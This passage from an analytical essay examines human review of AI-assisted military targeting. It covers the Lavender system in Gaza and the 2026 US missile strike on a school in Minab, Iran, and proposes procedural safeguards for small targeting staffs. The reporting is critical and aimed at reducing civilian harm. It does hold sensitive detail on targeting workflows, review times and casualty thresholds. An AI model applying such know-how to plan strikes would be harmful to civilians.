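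The check could catch a mistake only when the reviewer heard a woman's voice. A reviewer would reject the target if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but approve it if he had given it to his son or brother. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind. In the terms used earlier, *d* was high for women and zero for civilian men, so the review was nominal for most of the mistakes B. describes.

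If 10 per cent of all 37,000 people were wrongly marked, that would be 3,700 people. A sample of 300 would put the true number between about 2,400 and 5,000. A larger problem than sampling error is that the sample could not show the error rate for people added later. B. also said that on days without enough targets the army lowered the threshold, and the software then included police officers and civil defence workers. If 10 per cent of the first 20,000 names were wrong, and 30 per cent of another 17,000 added under a lower threshold were wrong, the total would be 7,100 wrong names, or 19 per cent.

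The definition of an error also depended on who counted as a militant. One source who had worked with Lavender's data science team said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. A reviewer who counted such people as Hamas could have scored the software as accurate when it marked a civilian.

The army may since have become able to measure Lavender's errors. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes an intelligence database of 47,653 people whom the army considered active militants. Sources said the names came from the armed groups' internal documents, which the journalists could not verify. Comparing that list with the names Lavender marked in 2023 would give at least a rough error rate, provided that Lavender had not helped to compile the list. In May 2025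 the database recorded about 8,900 of these people as dead or probably dead. Their small share of all deaths in Gaza does not measure misidentification, because a strike on a correctly identified militant could also kill the militant's family and neighbours.

A name that passed the check went into tracking software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, which alerted an officer when the person seemed to have come home. Abraham reports that strikes sometimes hit a house when the target was not there, because officers had not verified the location in real time. A longer identity check would not have prevented this error.

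New testimony appeared in September 2026 in the documentary *NAZA* (the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage), which Abraham directed with Rachel Szor. The directors' statement, +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), says that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and that in many cases the target turned out to be absent. According to Internazionale's *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (2026), officers in the film say that the software drew on thousands of hacked phones and that the words "daddy's home" on a child's phone were enough to trigger a strike. The film is only partly independent of the 2024 article, since Abraham worked on both and the directors had already published some of the testimony in articles.

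### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military has answered these claims at least three times. In April 2024 it told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people whom forces could attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

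In a longer explanation published that June, the IDF says that a trained and authorised analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander considers legal and humanitarian advice before deciding whether to strike. It says that neither the Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for identifying a target, however accurate the tool is. According to the IDF, the tools make analysis more precise and less prone to error by giving analysts easier access to relevant and current information.

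The Israeli military replied to the film *NAZA* on 1 October 2026. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) lists the reply's seven points, which included that AI has never independently selected targets and that binding directives have never automatically authorised a fixed number of civilian deaths. One person in the film alleged that the military had approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians. The military denied approving any strike expected to kill that many civilians or close to it. It also said it assesses the results of its strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents.

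The IDF also argued that the witnesses mostly saw the early intelligence stages, and that the film left out the planners, lawyers and commanders who approve or reject strikes (Shapiro, 2026, *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*). This is a fair objection to what intelligence officers say about the final decision. It is weaker on identification, which the military itself describes as the job of intelligence officers. A lawyer who receives a file on a confirmed militant can ask about the neighbours, but may have no reason to suspect that the man on the phone is the militant's brother.

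### Where the accounts conflict

Some of the dispute is about wording. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly consistent because in both, software gathers the data and a person acts on it. The article's main question is what happened after the software's initial analysis.

| Question | Officers' account | Military's account | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
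| Did a person approve each target? | Yes, sometimes in seconds | Yes, at several levels | Yes |
| Was Lavender's output an approved strike list? | Nearly, since only a check for men and a check of civilian harm remained | No, it is a database for analysts | Formally, yes |
| Did Lavender estimate who was a militant? | Yes, with a score | No | No |
| Did analysts examine the evidence independently? | Not for junior suspects | The rules require it | Only if practice departed from the rules |
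| Did the army set civilian casualty limits in advance? | Yes, 15 or 20 for a junior suspect | No, commanders assess each strike | Only if practice departed from the rules |

There is evidence from inside the military against its denial about the scores. In 2023 the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University. In footage Abraham obtained, the officer describes a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and says the unit ranks the results and sets a threshold. He did not name Lavender, and he stressed that people make the decisions. Three people familiar with the systems also told The Washington Post that Lavender gave people scores. The military's longer explanation does not mention scores.

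The last two disagreements are harder to settle because the military mostly cites its directives, while the officers describe what they did. An officer with a long list may spend 20 seconds on each name even when a directive requires an independent examination. To refute the officers, the military would need records of how long analysts spent on each target, which sources they opened and how many names they rejected, but it has published no such records.

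### The conditions for a real review

Twenty seconds was enough to recognise a man's voice but not to establish that he belonged to an armed group. The shortage of time was partly a choice. Checking all 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. At one hour each, it takes 37,000 hours, which 200 analysts working ten-hour days could finish in under three weeks. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says the military's targeting directorate had hundreds of soldiers and analysts. They had other work, and an hour per name might not have been enough. But one intelligence source told Abraham that the checks were short because a junior militant was not worth the manpower.

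The reviewers also had little independent information. If the voice came from the same phone that had produced the score, they could not tell from it that the software had linked the phone to the wrong man. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools in use in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The military's procedure would be better than what the officers describe. For the Gospel, it requires an analyst to examine the sources behind a suggestion, and additional ones "to the extent additional sources are relevant". But an analyst could follow this rule and still confirm a mistake from the records that had caused it, as the reviewers of the Belgrade target did.

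Competence depends partly on whom the intelligence service employs. Misbar's *Investigation Uncovers Decade-Long Use of Israel’s Secretive AI System in Gaza Attacks* (2025), another summary of the Washington Post investigation, reports that Unit 8200 cut Arabic-language specialists, removed leaders who resisted AI and closed groups that did not work on data mining. By October 2023, one source said, 60 per cent of its staff had engineering and technical jobs, twice the share of a decade earlier. Engineers who can improve a model may not understand a joke or a nickname in an intercepted call. Lack of skill does not explain B.'s 20 seconds, however, because he was a senior officer who had stopped using whatever skill he had.

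Reviewers could reject a target who was a woman, and the military's rules let approving officers and commanders refuse any target. But the officers said that when Lavender marked a man, they had to treat that essentially as an order. Adding targets was easier than rejecting them. One source added about 1,200 new people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and said that nobody at a high level made such decisions.

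Little is known about penalties for refusing to approve a target. The officers describe superiors shouting for more targets, but do not describe anyone losing a post for rejecting a name. The directors of *NAZA* say that intelligence personnel almost never refused or resisted. The Unit 8200 leaders who lost their posts had opposed a technology rather than a particular target, but their removal may have discouraged others from questioning the technology's output.

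If the officers are right, the people checking junior suspects had too little time and too little independent information, and their authority to reject a target was limited. If the military's procedure was followed, analysts examined the sources and could reject a target, but how much time they had is unknown. Much less is public about how people checked the buildings the Gospel recommended. Yeni Şafak's *Israel's AI system used in Gaza attacks has decades of history*, a second-hand report, says soldiers' evaluation time fell to as little as three minutes. The 20-second figure should not be applied to every Israeli target.

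### Software and policy

People, not software, made several of the choices that made the strikes so deadly. Two sources told Abraham that in the first weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect, up from none previously. For some senior commanders it accepted more than 100. The article, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, compares this with the American campaign against the Islamic State, which typically allowed no civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level commander. An American general recalled needing special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike that risked killing 15 civilians.

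An example from an officer whom Abraham calls A. shows how much these limits matter. A. imagined a house with one militant and ten civilians inside. Suppose the army bombs 100 such houses, everyone inside dies, and ten of the supposed militants are civilians. The strikes would kill 1,010 civilians. A perfect identity check would stop ten strikes and reduce civilian deaths to 900, a drop of about 11 per cent. A limit of five civilians per strike, which B. says was in force for a time, would stop all 100 strikes while the families were at home. Real houses vary and some people survive, but under a permissive limit most of the deaths would still occur even with an excellent identity check.

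Software still mattered because it identified the people to be targeted under the policy. B. said the army had not known who the junior militants were and could hardly have hunted tens of thousands of them at home without Lavender. The demand for targets came from senior leaders. Ben Daniel cites a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked at a cabinet meeting, about 48 hours into the war, why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Ben Daniel, who regards the campaign as genocide, argues that Israel's leaders had the intent and that AI gave them the means to act on it.

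It is less certain what the army would have done without the software. Netanyahu reportedly said he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down, so the army may have bombed with even less selection. One of Abraham's sources considered Lavender's targets more ethical than the evacuated high-rises that the army destroyed for deterrence. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a serious argument for using software to propose names, but not for accepting them without checks. It would be stronger if anyone had measured how often grieving soldiers chose the wrong man.

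## The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, during lessons. It was the worst known American mistake of the war. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Staff had apparently aimed at the school building itself, believing it was part of the base. The building had been in US target files for years, whereas the disputed checks in Gaza concerned people whom software had picked out.

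Counts of the dead range from about 150 to nearly 200. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Iranian officials have said more than 175 people died. That would be the most civilians killed in one American attack since 1991, when the bombing of a shelter in Iraq killed more than 400. Accounts also differ on whether two or three missiles hit the site.

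The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Most of what is known about the causes comes from people familiar with the inquiry or the targeting, who spoke anonymously to American news organisations. They consistently blame out-of-date information but stress different reasons why it had not been corrected before the attack.

### A target entry that stayed wrong for years

In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base are one compound. By 2016, a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, adds that the watchtowers were gone, a sports field covered the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. Bloomberg dates the finished walls and entrances to 2017 and found a football pitch and playground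 markings in a 2018 image.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US military with target data, continued to list the building as military. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the military's inquiry had preliminarily found that officers at Central Command used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike.

ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of a June report by Katrina Manson for Bloomberg, reports that an intelligence analyst studying possible future targets in Iran noticed that a school now stood on the site. In 2019 the analyst recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the site repeatedly in later years without correcting the database. As in Belgrade in 1999, the government had the right information, but not where reviewers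 would see it.

At least two of the tools in which analysts record what they see in images have never been connected to the official database, MIDB, which was a known weakness. MIDB dates from the 1980s and depends on people typing in updates. A more automated replacement, MARS, is years late. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

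According to The New York Times, targeting staff used pictures of the site that nobody had updated for seven years. The pictures would therefore date from about early 2019, when the walls and playground markings were already there. If these dates are roughly right, the pictures showed a school, so their age cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps nobody examined them closely, or the people who did were only confirming that the base was still there.

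Keeping such a list current takes a lot of labour. In the mid-2010s some of the target data for Syria was 10 to 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, updating several thousand old targets there took more than a year. If the list for Iran had 5,000 entries and each needed one hour of checking a year, three full-time people could do the work. At ten hours per entry, which may be closer to what the North Korean update required, it would take about 30 people.

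### Warnings before the war

The databases also contained warnings that their information was old. *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) recounts a CNN report of 7 July that senior commanders had received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Commanders approved the targets anyway. Two of CNN's three sources said they did so for "expediency", because they were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war.

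According to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of the same report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, both MIDB and MARS indicated that information on the Iranian targets needed updating before use. But Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts started with a "high tier" of mobile ones, such as missile launchers and aircraft, that posed the most direct threat to US forces. When the war began, the information on many lower-tier targets, including the site in Minab, was still old, in some cases by a decade.

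Checking the most dangerous targets first was sensible, but it doesn't explain why unchecked fixed sites stayed on the list for the opening day. A naval base can't move, so Central Command could have struck it two days later, after someone had checked a new image. The military might answer that a surprise attack catches boats, missiles and crews before they disperse. Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base, which would support that answer. But if the base was so urgent, it should have been among the first targets that analysts updated.

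The warnings apparently concerned the age of the information on many targets. Nothing public suggests that any of them identified this building as a school. A commander who sees the same alert on hundreds of entries learns little about which entry is wrong and may get used to ignoring it. But the alerts did indicate which entries to check. If, hypothetically, 300 of the first day's targets had carried an alert, 15 people could have checked them all in two ten-hour days, at one hour per target.

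### Cuts to the civilian harm teams

The Pentagon had recently built up a staff whose job was to look for places like the school. ProPublica describes an ambitious programme to reduce civilian harm, with a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Bryant, one of its senior advisers, lost his post in the cuts of spring 2025. The programme was largely dismantled under Defense Secretary Hegseth, who had made "lethality" a top priority.

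Bloomberg reported that the 90 per cent cut left fewer than 20 people working on civilian harm across the department. At Central Command, the civilian harm team went from ten people to one. No civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. According to TribLIVE, Central Command's spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, denied that only one person had the job but gave no other number, citing the investigation. The Economist had earlier reported a reduction to a third, which would leave three or four of the ten.

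A full team might well have found the school, because finding it did not require secret intelligence. The school had a website and had been online for years, according to *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years-long online presence*, a Reuters investigation carried by Aaj News. It also appeared in Iranian business listings. If checking each target on maps and the web took ten minutes, ten people could have covered 1,000 targets in about 17 hours each. One person would have needed 167 hours, or nearly 17 ten-hour days.

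But the larger staff had not corrected the mistake either, although the building had been a school for most of a decade by the time of the cuts. A former Pentagon official told TribLIVE that people there had known before the cuts that the no-strike list was out of date, and that work on updating it then stopped. The cuts did not create the error, but they removed people who might have caught it in the last weeks, when commanders had decided which of the thousands of listed sites they would bomb.

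### Vetting in minutes with Maven

Those last weeks were hurried. Bloomberg found that the order for an extensive assault came in the final days of February. Staff used Maven to build and vet proposed target lists in minutes, work that used to take hours.

Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. If so, they made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. Their expectation is understandable, because a program that shows so many data sources on one screen looks as though it has compared them.

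Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Its claim about the data is fair, since the Defense Intelligence Agency runs both databases. Whether Palantir should have made Maven look for deficiencies depends on what the Pentagon had ordered and what the company had told users the software would check, neither of which is public. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that such a check was feasible but does not prove the company had promised one.

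CNN's sources say the databases warned that the information was old, while Bloomberg's say Maven flagged nothing. Nobody has published a record of what Maven displayed, but the accounts could both be right if it showed the target without the warning. In that case, the software removed a safeguard that the older system had. If Maven did show the warning, staff had the information they needed and went ahead, and the complaint about the software is much weaker.

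It is also unclear how much AI in the narrower sense was involved. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), an interview with the legal researcher Marta Bo, cites reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve the part of Maven that runs on Anthropic's language model Claude. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes further than the findings in the article, which also include old intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts.

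### Competing explanations

| Explanation | Main evidence for it | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| People missed what software could have caught | The school was visible in images and online | An analyst did notice it in 2019 |
| Haste and thinner staffs | Bypassed warnings, pressure for targets, cuts to the civilian harm team | The entry had been wrong for years before the rush |
| Reliance on Maven | Staff expected it to flag old data | Commanders reportedly had warnings from elsewhere |
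| Unconnected databases | The 2019 note never reached the official list | Commanders could have ordered a new check without seeing the note |

Albergotti argues that the strike resulted from human error. His sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. They said that a closer analysis of the imagery or a simple internet search could have prevented the strike, and that AI would probably not have made this mistake because it can take in far more information. They also said the military mainly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, so it may never have used AI to examine this site.

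That article appeared in March, three months before Bloomberg reported the 2019 note. The note weakens the contrast between careless people and attentive software, because a person had seen the school and the computer systems had no way to pass on the finding. Software that compares images would have helped only if somebody had run it on an old, familiar target and acted on the result. Most sites change in some way over ten years. If the software had flagged changes at 600 of 1,000 sites, the school would have been one of 600 cases for analysts to review in the same few days.

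The explanations are mostly compatible. The unconnected databases explain how the mistake lasted until 2026, and the haste explains why it wasn't caught in the final check. The bypassed warnings are the most serious point if CNN's sources are right, because the commanders involved would have known that the information was old, whereas an analyst who overlooks a playground doesn't know that anything needs checking.

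The case is mixed evidence for the argument about small targeting cells. A large intelligence workforce kept the wrong entry on file for years, so more reviewers of the same kind would probably not have helped. The cut to a team of ten, whose members asked a different question from everyone else, may have mattered. Targeteers were also scarce long before Maven spread. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, called targeting a moribund career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. He could hardly find people for it in 2017. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

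### Years in which to check a deliberate target

The former military leaders who spoke to Albergotti said the compound in Minab was a deliberate target. It had probably been on Central Command's list for a long time, and military lawyers could examine that list. Staff had about nine years after the walls went up to take the building off the list, rather than 72 seconds to identify it. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer at CSIS, told Reuters that the lesson was to review such lists periodically.

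Albergotti's sources said people normally also look over the targets 24 to 48 hours before an attack and send anything odd for computer analysis of the images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that analysis here, or whether Central Command used the optional vetting step. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping the vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

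The five conditions for a real review help show what went wrong. The reviewers had plenty of time until the last days, and then very little. They could have had independent information, since newer commercial images and the school's website were available to anyone, but they seem to have relied on the agency's entry and old pictures. Competence was probably the smallest problem, because recognising a painted football pitch takes no rare skill and the analyst in 2019 had done it.

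The analyst who knew about the school could write a note, but the note did not change the official entry or put the target on hold. The commanders could have put it on hold, but they apparently knew only that its file was old. A rule suspending any target with an unanswered doubt would have worked only if the analyst's doubt had reached the official system.

The evidence on the last condition, freedom from penalties, is indirect. CNN's sources describe heavy pressure from the top of the Pentagon to deliver targets. Cohen also reports that General Jeffrey Kruse lost his post as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency after its assessment of earlier strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claims about them. That dispute was about damage, not about refusing a target, and there is no report of anyone being penalized for objecting to the Minab site. Still, analysts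 at the agency had reason to think that unwelcome findings could bring penalties.

On this evidence, at least in the lower tier, review was in name only for buildings whose use had changed since their entries were last updated. Review may have worked well for mobile launchers, which analysts had just re-examined. One strike can't show how many other old entries were wrong, and the Pentagon has not said how many lower-tier targets it struck without updating their entries.

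### Who could be held responsible

Three legal assessments from March 2026 agree that the strike probably broke the law of war, though they differ on whether it could be a crime. All three predate the reports about the 2019 note and the bypassed warnings.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the preliminary findings as evidence of a violation, not merely a "blameless mistake". It mainly argues that US forces had a duty to take all feasible precautions and clearly did not. The organisation wants the United States to publish its findings, compensate the victims and discipline or prosecute those responsible.

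Just Security separates two breaches. The first is a breach of distinction, the rule that forces may attack only military objectives. The United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief about a target satisfies this rule, so the dispute is about whether the belief was reasonable. The second is a breach of the duty to verify targets, which applies even if everyone involved sincerely believed the target was lawful. Just Security finds it hard to see how relying on data that was years out of date could count as doing everything feasible to verify a fixed site that satellites could photograph freely.

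According to Just Security, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first missile and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. To assess precautions, investigators would also have to establish whether anyone could have reassessed the target between impacts, or whether all the missiles were already on their way.

The disagreement about war crimes concerns the state of mind of the people involved. Human Rights Watch says a serious violation is a war crime if someone commits it deliberately or recklessly. Just Security applies the stricter test in the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. That test generally requires intent and knowledge. The United States is not a party to the treaty. On the facts known in March, Just Security considered a conviction unlikely, because nobody involved appeared to have known that the building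 was a school.

Bo goes further in the Asser Institute's interview. She accepts that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but says that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She thinks it would be hard to argue that the targeteers had not at least consciously accepted the risk. That was a large step from what was public at the time, since a person who believes a building is a barracks has not accepted the risk of hitting a school. CNN's later report strengthens her argument, because commanders who used information after being told it was too old may have been aware of some risk. But a general warning about old files is much weaker evidence than a warning about this building, and Just Security's doubts about a commander's criminal responsibility rested on the absence of a specific warning.

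Just Security considers a charge of dereliction of duty more realistic. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for American service members, makes it an offence to fail to perform a known duty, even through negligence. Prosecutors would have to tie the failure to a particular person, but would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. Article 92 covers only people in uniform, so a civilian analyst who left the entry unchanged could not be charged under it.

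Finding that person could be hard, because so many people shared the duty. Just Security says they included Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the approving commander, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency's role did not relieve them of responsibility. A lawyer who reviewed the file would have read the same wrong label as everyone else, which Just Security takes as a sign of systemic failure. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings are more exposed, because they made an identifiable choice.

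None of the three assessments assigns legal responsibility to Palantir. Bo says planners can configure systems of this kind to flag old data and prompt further checks. She would count a failure to do so as a breach of the duty to take precautions, which would make the military responsible. Just Security warns that such software may have given an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence", but says a person must remain accountable for the approval.

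### The unpublished investigation

Cohen reports that within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible for hitting the school. One of CNN's sources said officials understood within days how the mistake had happened. By 12 March the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation. Michigan Public (2026) expected it to take months and to include interviews with planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike.

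A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a report in April, which Central Command then kept for further review. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN's sources called that omission unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. The official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace this stage.

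Central Command also gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not use them to look for similar mistakes. President Trump, who had first suggested that Iran was to blame, said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us", according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified version of the findings within a week. The Pentagon answered that the investigation was continuing.

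In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, although it had been nearly finished for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) carried the news. By early December, the Pentagon had still not released the report.

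## Ways to keep review effective with a small staff

The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* summarises Bloomberg's September 2026 account of how the military changed its software and some of its procedures while the Pentagon's report on the Minab strike stayed unpublished. Palantir worked with Central Command and the Pentagon office responsible for Maven on dozens of updates to the software. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command also feeds in more publicly available intelligence and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

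These changes mainly improve information, one of the five conditions for a real review. Erfan quotes a Palantir statement to Bloomberg that the new functions flag "inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". There are no public figures for how many such errors the functions have found or how often they wrongly flag a good target.

Maven still can't remove a target from a list or correct the military's official databases, so a flag is only advice. The wrong entry stays in the database for the next person who builds a list from it. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 had much the same problem.

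### Whether a machine can check a machine-assisted list

A second check is useful only if it can catch errors in the target list. If the software only rereads the database entry that put a building on the list, it will repeat any error in that entry, as European Command's check did before the Belgrade bombing. If it also searches school websites and recent satellite images, it has a chance of finding the error. Adding open-source material is therefore probably the most valuable of the changes.

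The choice of model for a recheck matters as well as the data. A vision model that has labelled a crane as a missile launcher will probably repeat the mistake when it rechecks. A model from another company might not, but two models trained on similar pictures can share a weakness. Crootof describes a test by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which eight Marines fooled a system trained to recognise Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree. A second system also trained on pictures of Marines walking would presumably have missed them too.

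Even a fairly good machine check can reduce the number of errors a cell catches if reviewers stop examining the targets it doesn't flag. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 proposed targets, 10 are wrong, and reviewers find 6 of those without help. With the software, they act on 90 per cent of the wrong targets it flags but no longer examine unflagged ones. They then catch about 7 errors if the software flags 8 of them, but only 4 or 5 if it flags 5. In this example, the software has to flag two thirds of the errors for reviewers to catch as many as they did without it.

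False alarms matter too. If the software flags 8 of the 10 wrong targets and 5 per cent of the right ones, people have about 58 flags to resolve, and one in seven is a real error. At an hour each, six people could clear them in a ten-hour day. But if it flags 30 per cent of the right ones, there are about 305 flags, and few people will keep reading them carefully for long when only one in 38 is a real error.

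### Blocking approval when the evidence is old

CNN's sources say that commanders had warnings about old intelligence before the war and approved the targets anyway. Warnings would be harder to ignore if the software blocked a target from going forward for approval when the newest evidence about its use was older than a set limit, perhaps an hour for a mobile launcher and six months for a building. Reviewers would then have more recent information, and junior staff would gain some of the authority they lack because they would no longer have to persuade a general to wait.

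The clock has to run from the date of the evidence, not the date of the last review. Staff reviewed the Minab site repeatedly after 2019, so a clock that restarted at each review would have shown the entry as current. A clock tied to the images would have blocked the entry, because the images staff used were reportedly seven years old. Even then, someone could have attached a new image, confirmed that the naval base was still there and missed the playground. The block works only if the analyst has to answer a specific question about each building, such as who uses it now.

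Checking 5,000 fixed targets every six months, at an hour per check, would take 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time people. It would take several times as many if each check took as long as the update of the North Korean list apparently did. Blocking strikes on targets whose checks have expired would slow strikes less than it seems, because the block would mostly affect fixed sites, and a strike on a building can usually wait for a new image. Surprise attacks are the exception, and commanders would want to be able to override the block for them. They should have to sign each override by name and give a reason, or the block will soon be no more than another warning.

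The evidence that a block would help comes from Minab and is indirect. The strike there followed ignored warnings, but that doesn't prove a block would have prevented it. Central Command's tighter procedures for refreshing targets have the same purpose, but it is not publicly known whether the software enforces them.

### Spending time where civilians may be present

A cell can also divide the same total review time differently, without hiring anyone or slowing the strikes overall. Split evenly, 100 hours of review for 1,000 targets gives each target six minutes. If 800 of them are ships at sea or vehicles in empty desert, reviewers could spend a minute and a half on each of those and 24 minutes on each of the other 200.

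It is hard to tell which targets are risky before anyone has examined them. US files listed the school in Minab as part of a military base, so sorting by the recorded label would have put it among the low-risk targets. It would be better to sort targets by what could be wrong in their files. Any building in a town might have civilian users, whatever its file says, and the risk is higher if the file is old. Public maps and population data can help because they don't come from the target database.

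Before the war with Iran, Central Command sorted its targets by the danger they posed to American forces. Sorting by danger to civilians would have produced nearly the opposite order. Both are reasonable ways to use limited staff time, so a headquarters needs someone whose job is to argue for sorting by danger to civilians. According to Crootof, the Pentagon hired about 166 people for such work under the 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm. Fewer than 20 remained after the cuts.

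Software could do some of this. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help militaries improve their record on civilian harm. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis, quotes Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, as saying that armed forces seldom request features for this purpose and so go without them.

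### A second reader who starts from the raw sources

The most direct way to counter automation bias is to have one person examine a proposed target before seeing the software's output. This person would get a location and images from several dates, with no label or yellow box, and would write down what the place appears to be. The system would then compare that answer with the proposal and put the target on hold if they differed. This would provide the independent information that all five reviews of the Belgrade target lacked.

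Albergotti gives a reason to require satellite photographs from several dates. He writes that reviewers who did not compare current photographs of Minab with older ones would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. A second reviewer looking at the same old photograph would have made the same mistake.

Readers may defer to the system even after forming their own view. In the drone experiment, participants answered before the robot gave its opinion, and they still reversed more than half of the answers it disagreed with. The system should therefore record the first answer permanently and send any disagreement to a third person, so that the reader can't resolve it just by switching to the system's answer.

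A separate reading takes many staff hours. At 20 minutes each, the 200 risky targets in the earlier example would take 67 hours, or about seven people working for ten hours. A cell of 20 could not spare seven people on most days, though the readers could work from another headquarters. This remedy also suits fast-moving targets least. If a launcher may leave in ten minutes, the separate reading would have to happen at the same time as all the other work, and commanders would often decide before they received it.

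### Wrong cases planted in exercises

All these remedies are meant to raise *d*, the share of wrong targets that reviewers reject. A headquarters can test whether they do by adding targets known to be wrong to an exercise and counting how many the reviewers reject. It must also count how many correct targets they reject, because reviewers who have been warned to expect planted errors may reject more of everything.

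Fifty planted cases would give a usable estimate of *d*. If reviewers caught 40, *d* would be 80 per cent, with a plausible range from about 67 to 89 per cent. The cases should include different kinds of error, such as a tractor labelled as a tank, a clinic in a former barracks and an embassy that has moved, because reviewers may catch most errors about vehicles and none about buildings. At an hour per case, preparing the set would take one person about a week, and running the exercise would take further time.

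Planting cases with deliberate errors could also keep reviewers alert. If one case in 50 is a plant and each check takes five minutes, a reviewer meets one roughly every four hours, even when the software is almost never wrong, and learns afterwards whether he or she caught it. Airport security services do something similar by projecting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage. A targeting cell could not safely do this with its live list, since a missed plant might lead to a real strike, but it could run the test on a copy of the system that has no connection to any weapon.

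The 18th Airborne Corps's exercises already bring together practice targets, soldiers and software developers, so testing reviewers there could start soon. If the organisers varied the time allowed, they would also learn how fast a reviewer can work before *d* drops. Every argument about pace depends on that figure, and nobody has published it.

### Limits on approvals, and who may approve

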